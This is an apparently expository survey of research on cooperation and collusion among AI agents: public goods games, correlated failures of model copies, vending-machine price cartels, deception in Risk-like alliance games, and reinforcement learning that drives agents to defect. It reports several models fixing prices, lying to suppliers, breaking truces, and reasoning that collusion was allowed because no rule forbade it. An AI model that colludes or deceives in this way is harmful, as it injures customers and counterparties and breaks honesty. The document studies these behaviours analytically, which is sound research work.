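Agents with a private channel can also choose who hears a message. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, compared private and public talk in a public goods game. Five copies of a model played for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6 on contributions. On average, agents cooperated 59% of the time with no talk, 70% with private messages alone, 92% with public messages alone and 92% with both.

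These figures count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token looks the same as one that gives 20. The average contributions are more informative:

| Model | No talk | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
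| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Four models did better with private messages than with no messages, and GPT-4o did equally well either way. Only Gemini did worse, with its cooperation rate falling from 55.5% to 31.5%. That fall may not be real, because Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in another run of the same game without messages, and the gap between those two runs is larger than the supposed effect of private messages. Each condition had only five games, and Seyedin and colleagues give no margins of error. The advantage of public over private messages is more convincing, because all six models contributed more when messages were public.

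Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages lead to side deals and unenforceable promises, while public ones create norms. But public promises were unenforceable too, and the payoffs offer a simpler explanation. With five players, each gets back 0.32 for every token in the pot. If two players privately agree to contribute one more token each, each gets back only 0.64, so both lose even if they keep the deal. Three players would also lose, getting back 0.96 each. The deal benefits its members only if at least four take part, since four would get back 1.28 each.

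A public message can reach all four other players at once, and each knows that the others have seen it. An agent could send only one private message a round, so forming a coalition of four would take several rounds, and no member could check what the others had heard. An agent could also promise different things to different partners without anyone noticing. These explanations have not been tested directly, but in related games with elected managers, agents kept only 18% of the traceable deals that traded votes for rewards.

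Qwen contributed more when it could send public messages than when it could not communicate, but a third of its public messages containing a promise overstated how much it would give.

### Copies that make the same move

All five players in each of those games were copies of one model, as is common in practice. Copies can all make the same harmful choice at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic describes this result in one sentence, without figures, so how often it happens is unknown.

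One possible cause is a known last round. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players plan to defect only in the last round. Each would get 28 in total. A player who defects one round earlier gets 30 and leaves its partner with 25. But if two copies of the same agent both reason this way and defect from round nine, neither gets the payoff of 5, and each totals 26.

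In theory, selfish players would do even worse, because they would defect from the start. People vary more, and some still cooperate in the last round. Players are less tempted to defect first when they don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95% through the last round.

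Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of the same model give the same answer. They asked 16 models and a group of people for simple answers, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, without communication. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, copies agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Copies of many models wrote that they should pick something obscure, but picked the same obscure answer. Making the output more random helped copies give different answers but made them worse at matching.

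Similarity among agents helps in a stag hunt, and perhaps helps sellers keep prices high, but it hurts when one agent has to do something the others don't. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma in *When Agents Lie*, for example, 98% of the Llama agents and 60% of the Claude agents announced that they would volunteer. Yet the average payoff was −5 for both models, which is possible only if no agent volunteered in any of the 20 groups.

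Selfish players would sometimes fail here too. In the equilibrium where all five randomise in the same way, each volunteers about 36% of the time, and nobody volunteers in about 11% of groups. That does not explain why every group failed. Each agent probably expected one of the others to volunteer, and the announcements would have encouraged that expectation. Both models did much better in later rounds.

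*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this kind of failure from conformity, in which agents influence each other as they talk. Copies can fail together without communicating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Talking might have helped there, but it doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

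### Trusting too much and too little

A false message causes a failure only if the listener believes it. Anthropic tested how well Claude models notice a lying source. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict the honest ones, but nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

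Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Even a selfish player would benefit from catching the liar, because each wrong turn leaves it worse off, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain why the weaker models were fooled. Anthropic argues that models know in the abstract that sources can have motives, but don't act on this knowledge unless prompted.

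Agents also ignore others who are right, so more suspicion would not solve the problem. In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

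The agents in the second test had no conflict of interest, so in theory they had no reason to hide or doubt anything. Human groups make the same mistake when they discuss mainly what everyone already knows, as they tend to do. A listener that trusted every source less might catch more liars in the first test but would probably do worse in the second, where the one agent with unusual information is telling the truth. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at one without getting worse at the other.

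## What happens when competitors can talk to each other?

Rival sellers face a social dilemma, but their customers are better off when the sellers fail to solve it. If talking helps agents cooperate, it can also help them keep prices high.

### What a price floor is worth

Suppose two shops sell the same drink and each buys it wholesale for 10. A hundred customers want one drink each and will pay up to 20. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If the shops can charge 15 or 14, the profits are:

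| Own price | Rival charges 15 | Rival charges 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 250 | 0 |
| 14 | 400 | 200 |

Charging 14 is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both charge 14, each gains by cutting to 13 for the same reason. If the shops can set prices in cents, they keep undercutting each other until they are within two cents of the wholesale price, where neither makes any real profit.

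An agreed price floor of 15 therefore gains each shop almost 250 at the expense of the customers, who together spend 1,500 instead of about 1,000. The floor raises collective welfare if only the two shops are counted, but it is also collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group.

A price floor is harder to maintain with more sellers. Eight shops that share the market at 15 earn 62.50 each, while one that drops to 14.99 earns 499. If the shops meet repeatedly and any undercutting starts a permanent price war, the floor holds only if the discount factor is at least about 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which is one half for two shops, two thirds for three and seven eighths for eight.

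In a single round, a promise to respect the floor fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, like any promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Sellers with a private channel

In August 2026, Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with groups of three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

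Anthropic doesn't say which models played, how many games there were, or whether the agents kept to the floors. The last omission matters most, because a selfish seller would agree to a floor even if it planned to break it.

*Emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* quotes some similar proposals from sellers in a simulated auction. One seller offered to ask $79 if its rival asked at least $80, and to swap places for the next batch. Taking turns this way splits the profit between them, even though only one of them makes each sale. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro urged the other sellers to "stay firm and not undercut". An analyst had given that agent's game the maximum score for illegality, so the quotation is a poor guide to how sellers usually behave.

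### The vending machine cartels

The best-documented cartels come from a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI-agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored by its final bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the market is close to Bertrand's model.

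In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the arena. Inc. reports that Opus recruited one rival by mentioning that it already had an arrangement with another, which ran on GPT-5.2. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Later models varied a good deal:

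| Games reported in 2026 | Models | Price fixing |
|---|---|---|
| June (5 games) | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July (6 games) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game |
| September (4 games) | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which adds 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

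One of the July games matched the theory of cheap talk very closely. All three models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). If customers wanted 300 bottles, each seller would have earned $65 if all three kept the agreement, while a seller that undercut the others by one cent and took the whole market would have earned $192.

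According to Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news report, Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report Sol to the simulated management, reasoning that Sol had competed and not committed fraud. Opus then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol complained to management that Opus had broken the agreement and demanded a penalty. Management never intervened in any dispute.

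Opus's response cost it very little. When both machines charge $2.14, each earns 64 cents a bottle, only a cent less than under the agreement, and neither has an advantage. A betrayal therefore doesn't have to bring prices down much if the sellers match the lower price without undercutting it.

Opus 5 was no more reliable as a partner. It broke 11 truces across all the runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Customers benefit when agents break such truces.

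### Did the prompts invite it?

None of these agents was told to fix prices. Their goal was to make money, and they could talk privately with their rivals. In the vending arena, the only authority never acted. A human manager is also told to make a profit, but usually expects a cartel to end in fines or prison.

The models' reasoning suggests that they understood what they were doing. Opus 4.8 considered whether someone might report it for collusion, noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, and concluded that no rule forbade coordinating prices. It then agreed to the scheme and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion it turned down a similar plan as "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that when the model was honest, it was more from fear of consequences than from ethics. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in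 a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, before moving towards similar schemes.

Some models also wrote that their customers were simulated. An agent that colludes because it believes nobody will get hurt might behave better in a real shop, so these rates could overestimate real collusion. They could also underestimate it if real agents are pushed harder to make a profit. A useful control would be the same game with one added sentence stating that the law forbids price fixing and that the operator will obey it.

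The set-up doesn't make collusion inevitable, however. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times in its runs. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals from Opus 5, and neither of them colluded, but a lack of opportunity can't easily explain thirty refusals. Opus 5.5 still lied in other negotiations, telling one supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35. Whatever changed between the two versions therefore seems to have affected its willingness to join cartels in particular.

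### High prices without an agreement

In another version of its pricing game, Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but fierce competition between identical sellers would also produce matching prices, all just above 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far the prices stayed above cost, which would show whether the agents were colluding or competing.

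In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over many rounds with no way to send messages and no instruction to collude. The agents soon arrived at prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt had a large effect on how high prices rose, and prices were lower when the prompt reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents tried to avoid price wars, which helped keep prices up. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result means that agents can reach high prices without a private channel.

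Suppose the two shops both charge 15, and each will match any price cut the next day and stay at the lower price. A shop that drops to 14 earns 400 on the first day and 200 a day afterwards, instead of 250 every day. After four days it has made 1,000 either way, and from the fifth day it has made less than if it had stayed at 15. If both shops can foresee this, neither cuts its price, and they don't need to communicate to reach that outcome.

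Talk probably matters more for choosing a price than for enforcing it. The same threat can support a price of 12 or 18 as well as 15, so the sellers have to settle on one of many possible prices. With messages, they can do this in a single round, as in Anthropic's game with the private channel. Without messages, they have to find a common price by watching each other, which may take longer or end at a lower price.

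The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors to fix prices, but a seller that reads a rival's price and independently decides to match it has generally broken no law. The vending cartels left emails that a prosecutor could use, whereas two agents that had each worked out that cutting prices is unprofitable would leave none, though customers might pay just as much. For this reason, Fish and colleagues describe collusion that algorithms reach on their own as the hardest kind to regulate, although they add that it is also the hardest to sustain. Blocking private messages between pricing agents would make collusion less convenient, but it could remove the evidence without lowering prices.

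### Alliances when only one can win

Competitors can also cooperate in a contest that only one of them will win. Such a contest is pure conflict between two players, but when there are three or more, two can both improve their chances at a third's expense, much as a cartel gains at its customers' expense. Each ally must expect the other to turn on it at some point, because they can't both win.

The best-known example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a separate planning system. The planner chose Cicero's moves and predicted the other players' moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit those plans. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than double the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played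 more than once. Its messages mostly matched its plans at the time, although those plans could change later.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Diplomacy as a test because Cicero's success may owe more to its planning than to its diplomacy, and offers a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, seeing only those they hold or border. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to succeed wins. On each turn a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but nothing enforces the deals players make. Players can also send troops to strengthen an opponent.

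The study covered more than 1,100 games and 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of the games, one person played against three agents, drawn from six models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Agents then replayed the same starting positions without people:

| | People | Mixed pool of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
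| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder and gave away much less. O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable partners than the models, but this is true only in comparison with Gemini. The gap of about five points between people and the mixed pool could easily be due to chance.

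Keeping agreements is not the same as being honest. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the pool did, yet it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the pool. A player can hide its objective from an ally and still honour a promise not to attack. (People's rate of deception is unknown, because O'Neill and colleagues detected lies by reading the agents' private reasoning.)

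They then changed the instructions or options of one player and played 162 starting positions against the usual agents:

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Losing the ability to talk nearly halved the player's chance of winning, so alliances were useful even though nobody had to honour them. The result for players with a single partner could be due to chance, but these players kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6%, which fits the theory of repeated games.

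Deception did not clearly beat honest bargaining, since the last two rows differ by only three games. The deceptive player also remained a fairly dependable ally, keeping 62.2% of its agreements even though its rate of deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0% of negotiations. Because only one player can win, its extra wins came at the expense of the other three, and the same instruction could not have helped all four.

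These agents received much more explicit encouragement to collude than the pricing agents did. Their prompt included an instruction to form alliances, a reminder that deals were non-binding, and a tool named "Collude" for starting conversations. Deception is also part of the game, as bluffing is in poker. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well models can use an alliance than of how readily they would form or betray one elsewhere.

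### Rivalry between teams

Having a common opponent can make people more cooperative within their own group. A theory called super-additive cooperation holds that neither rivalry between groups nor repeated contact reliably sustains cooperation alone, but that the two together do. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this on three small models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could not send messages. Six copies of a model played each other as individuals, played as two teams of three but met only the opposing team, or played as two teams and met everyone. The percentages of cooperative choices were:

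| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most when they played both rivals and teammates, and they cooperated mainly with their teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

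The agents' instructions may explain the increase more simply than rivalry does. Agents playing as individuals were told to maximize their personal score, while those who played in teams and met everyone were told to maximize both group and personal scores. In the prompt's version of the game, two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points for the team, while one who exploits the other earns it only 5. An agent trying to maximize the team's total therefore has no reason to defect against a teammate. Agents in the rivals-only condition never met a teammate, so that condition could not show any loyalty within the team.

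Six of the 15 matches in the full team tournament were between teammates. If agents had always cooperated with teammates, never with rivals, and played equally long matches, they would have cooperated 40% of the time, close to Phi's actual rate of 43%. First moves are harder to explain this way, because agents didn't yet know which team their opponent was on. Phi cooperated on 43% of first moves in the full team tournament and 29% in each of the others. But two of an agent's five possible opponents in the full team tournament were teammates, so cooperating first was a more reasonable risk than it would be against an opponent sure to be a rival. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experiment would have to give agents the same teammates and the same team goal, with and without an opposing team to beat.

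## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning lead agents to defect?

Most of the experiments so far tested finished language models. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, and as agents deal more with each other, some of that training is likely to involve social dilemmas. Agents that each learn only from their own reward tend to learn to defect. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows why.

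### The slope in a single round

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Weighting the four possible results by how likely they are gives the player an average payoff of

V = 3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

A learner trying to raise V uses the gradient of V in p, the rate at which V changes with p. Here the gradient is −(1 + q), which lies between −2 and −1 because q is a probability. It is negative whatever the partner does, so the learner always gains by cooperating a little less. The gradient is steepest when the partner always cooperates, so a generous partner speeds up the move towards defection.

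A learner can come to defect without knowing the payoffs or doing any calculus. A typical algorithm tries both actions, compares each reward with the average, and makes the actions that did better than average more likely. If the partner cooperates with probability q = 0.8, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 4.2. The difference is 1.8, or 1 + q, so trial and error makes defection more likely.

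Suppose two learners start out cooperating 90% of the time, and each changes its probability of cooperating by a hundredth of the gradient at every step. After 64 steps neither cooperates at all, and their average payoff has dropped from 2.89 to 1. At each step, a learner's own change raised its payoff, but its partner's change lowered it by more.

An agent that always cooperates escapes this, because it never finds out what reward defecting would bring. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness during training, so even a very cooperative one will occasionally defect and receive that reward.

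The gradient does not include the partner's payoff. Raising p lowers the player's own payoff by 1 + q but raises the partner's by 4 − q, which is at least 3. If each learner's reward were the sum of both payoffs, the gradient would be 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so both players would learn to cooperate.

The standard method, naive MARL, has each agent maximise its own reward while treating the others as a fixed part of the environment. The algorithm therefore calculates the effect of changing p as if q would stay the same, even when the partner is a copy that is about to change in the same way. This leaves out the gain from changing together. If p and q were always equal, each player's average payoff would be 1 + 3p − p², which keeps rising from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1.

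The gradient favours defection at every q only in games where defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. In the stag hunt from the first table of games, the gradient is 3q − 1, so two learners that both start with a probability of cooperating above one third end up cooperating. In snowdrift it is 1 − 3q, and two learners usually diverge until one always digs and the other never does.

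### Why repetition doesn't rescue naive learners

When the same players meet again, cooperating now can make the partner more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the player has cooperated, and with probability b after the player has defected. Cooperating in this round then raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by a − b. From the formula for V, a partner's cooperation is worth 4 − p to the player. If the player's own later moves don't depend on this one, cooperating now pays when

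δ(a − b)(4 − p) ≥ 1 + q.

When both players cooperate nearly all the time, this becomes 3δ(a − b) ≥ 2. Against tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, so δ has to be at least two thirds, as in the earlier calculation. If δ is 0.9, a − b has to be at least 0.74, which means the partner must be at least 74 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

The moves of a small, untrained network depend little on what its partner did, so a − b is close to zero. The gradient is then almost the same as in a single-round game, and both agents start to learn defection before either has learned to reciprocate.

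Learning to reciprocate is harder still. An agent that starts returning cooperation gives up the same 1 + q each time, and it recovers this within the current game only if its partner already responds to its actions. The larger benefit would come later, once the partner had learned that cooperating with this agent brings more reward. That benefit depends on a change in the partner's policy, which naive MARL treats as fixed. Opponent shaping, one of the proposed remedies, tries to account for that change.

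Language models can start training with a tendency to reciprocate. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 was 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, so an agent that learned against an unchanging Opus with δ at 0.9 would get more reward by cooperating. Two such models that learned together might stay cooperative, but they could also lose the habit of retaliating, and these figures don't determine which would happen. If both cooperate almost all the time, they rarely encounter a defection, so their rewards do little to maintain the habit. If it weakens enough, defecting again brings more reward than cooperating.

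Learning is also harder when an agent's partner is learning too. Du and colleagues point out that whenever one agent improves its policy, the others experience a change in their environment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, provably finds the best policy in a small environment with fixed rules, but the proof doesn't cover environments that contain other learners. For example, an agent might correctly estimate that cooperating earns 2.4 while its partner cooperates 80% of the time. If the partner then drops to 40%, that estimate is too high, because cooperating now earns 1.2.

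This error is harmless in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best move whatever the partner does. It can matter a lot in a repeated game, where an agent may learn to trust a partner just as the partner stops reciprocating, or give up on one that was about to start.

### Dilemmas in which no single move is cooperative

Whether a boat shows restraint by catching 10 tons of fish from a shared lake depends on how many fish are left and on what the boat does next month, so the catch can't simply be labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Researchers describe such situations as Markov games, which have a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward for each player at every step. In the lake, the state is the stock of fish. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma is the special case with only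 one state.

Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that in games like these, cooperation is a property of whole policies, not of single actions, and they defined a sequential social dilemma accordingly. The researcher sorts policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set by applying two cut-offs to some measure of behaviour, leaving out any policy that falls between them. Policies from these sets then play each other many times, and their average long-run rewards give the values of R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the four conditions for an ordinary social dilemma.

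Leibo and colleagues tried this on two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back some time after a player takes it. Either player can also fire a beam, and a player that takes two hits is out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly, but it leaves all the apples to the player who fired. The researchers counted frequent firing as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. A wolf that hunts alone counts as defecting.

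Each agent was a small neural network that learned from its own reward and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The agents learned to shoot each other when apples grew back slowly, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Where firing rates changed during learning, they almost always rose. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was bigger or when the area in which both got the reward was wider.

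Naive learners don't always learn to defect, even in games that can be social dilemmas. Whether they do depends on how much they gain by defecting. For example, in a game where agents collect apples and can remove each other, removing the other agent wastes time when there are more apples than one agent can collect.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more readily in both games, whereas patience helps cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, an agent has to shoot before it can collect the extra apples, so shooting is more worthwhile for a patient agent.

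Network size also mattered. Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the skills involved. In Gathering, defecting is harder than peacefully collecting apples because an agent has to hit a moving rival, while in Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone because agents have to coordinate. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so no one could have predicted the difference from a payoff table.

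### What trained agents learned to say

None of those agents could send messages. Two other early studies trained agents to talk while bargaining over a set of items. This bargaining is a mixed-motive game because both sides gain from a deal but each wants the better share.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate these conversations, then improved it by reinforcement learning, with its negotiation score as the reward. During this second stage, it practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. When both sides learned, their language drifted away from human language.

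They also tested a planning step, in which the agent thought of ten possible replies, simulated how the conversation might go after each, and sent the one with the best expected score. In negotiations with people, the results were:

| Version | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
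| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The last version scored higher than the people it faced, but no higher than the imitation model had. It bargained hard, often by rewording the same demand, and many people chose to walk away with nothing. The two sides together earned 10.5 points with the imitation model and only 8.8 with the last version. Against its practice partner, which rarely walked away, the last version had scored 8.3 points to the partner's 4.2. Training against that partner had taught it tactics that people wouldn't accept.

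Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent pretended to want something worthless so that it could give it up later as a concession. In one game only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball, and after the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. It got all 10 of its possible points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest. (Lewis and colleagues don't say how often it happened.)

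The second study, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), gave the agents no language to start with. Two agents took turns proposing how to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. Each knew only how much it valued each item itself. In the cheap talk version, the agents could not see each other's proposals and could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, which had no meaning unless the agents learned to give them one.

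Selfish agents, each rewarded for its own share, made no use of the symbols. They achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 77% without communication. Most of their messages repeated one symbol whatever the items were worth. Prosocial agents, rewarded for the sum of both shares, achieved 99% with the symbols and 95% without. One prosocial agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. A program that read their messages could work out the speaker's hidden values 81% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. For the selfish agents, the program did hardly better than guessing.

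Selfish agents could still negotiate when the signals meant something. They reached 87% when both the proposals and the symbols were visible. A proposal became binding once the other side accepted it, so it wasn't cheap talk.

Cao and colleagues connect the selfish agents' failure to communicate to Crawford and Sobel's theory. But that theory allows some honest communication when interests partly agree, and both agents stood to gain from giving each item to whoever valued it more. The failure probably has other causes. The agents had to invent a language and learn to trust it at the same time, so they started in the babbling equilibrium, where using the symbols well earned no reward. Cao and colleagues also suspect that one-off negotiations contributed, because there was no later round in which to punish a liar. Yet *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey,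 cites similar negative results for selfish agents in sequential social dilemmas, where play continues for many steps.

The prosocial agents had a weakness of their own. When a selfish agent met a group of ten that included one prosocial member, it took 81% of what it could possibly get from that member. When it could also tell the members apart, it took 96%. (Both figures are for agents that moved first and saw each other's proposals.)

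### Trust-and-Split

Language models avoid the first of these problems because their words already mean something. They have also picked up human norms about sharing and honesty. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is enough to keep them cooperative under naive MARL. They designed one of their three test games, Trust-and-Split, so that agents have to talk to do well.

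Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately receives a hand from rock-paper-scissors. The two hands always differ, so one beats the other.
2. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Neither player knows which it is until it learns the other's hand.
3. Each player sends one message, one after the other.
4. Both players then say at the same time how many of the 10 coins they want.
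5. If the two claims add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the coins go to the players in proportion to their claims.
6. Both players see the hands and the claims, and the next round begins.

The pair scores the most when the player with the winning hand takes all 10 coins, worth 100 points to that player, and the other takes none. If each player wins half the time, each averages 50 points a round. If both always claim all 10 coins, each gets 5 coins, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

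The other two cases follow from the same rule. Here "cooperate" means to state one's hand honestly and to claim 10 coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one:

| Own policy | Partner cooperates | Partner claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 25 |
| Claim everything | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation to defect. A player who claims everything gains 2.5 points a round, and the partner loses 25. The gradient is shallow, but it favours defection whatever the partner does.

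In theory, repetition should easily be enough to sustain cooperation. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming everything, but loses an average of 22.5 points in each later round if the partner responds by always claiming everything. Cooperation can therefore hold if the discount factor δ is at least 0.18, and Piche and colleagues trained with 0.96.

### What the language models learned

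The training used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself, and each agent's reward included only its own points. Games were grouped, and those in a group started from the same random seed, so the players got the same hands in each. For each round, the algorithm took an agent's total discounted reward from that round onwards and subtracted the average for the other games in the group. If the result was positive, the algorithm made the words the agent had produced in that round more likely.

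The other two games had no messages. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues disguised it by calling the actions A and B. In the other, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls by the same proportional rule and could see each other's values.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with rewards above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. By the end, agents in Split No-Comm claimed as much as they could of every item, including the ones they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split they earned 27.5 points each, compared with 49.9 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

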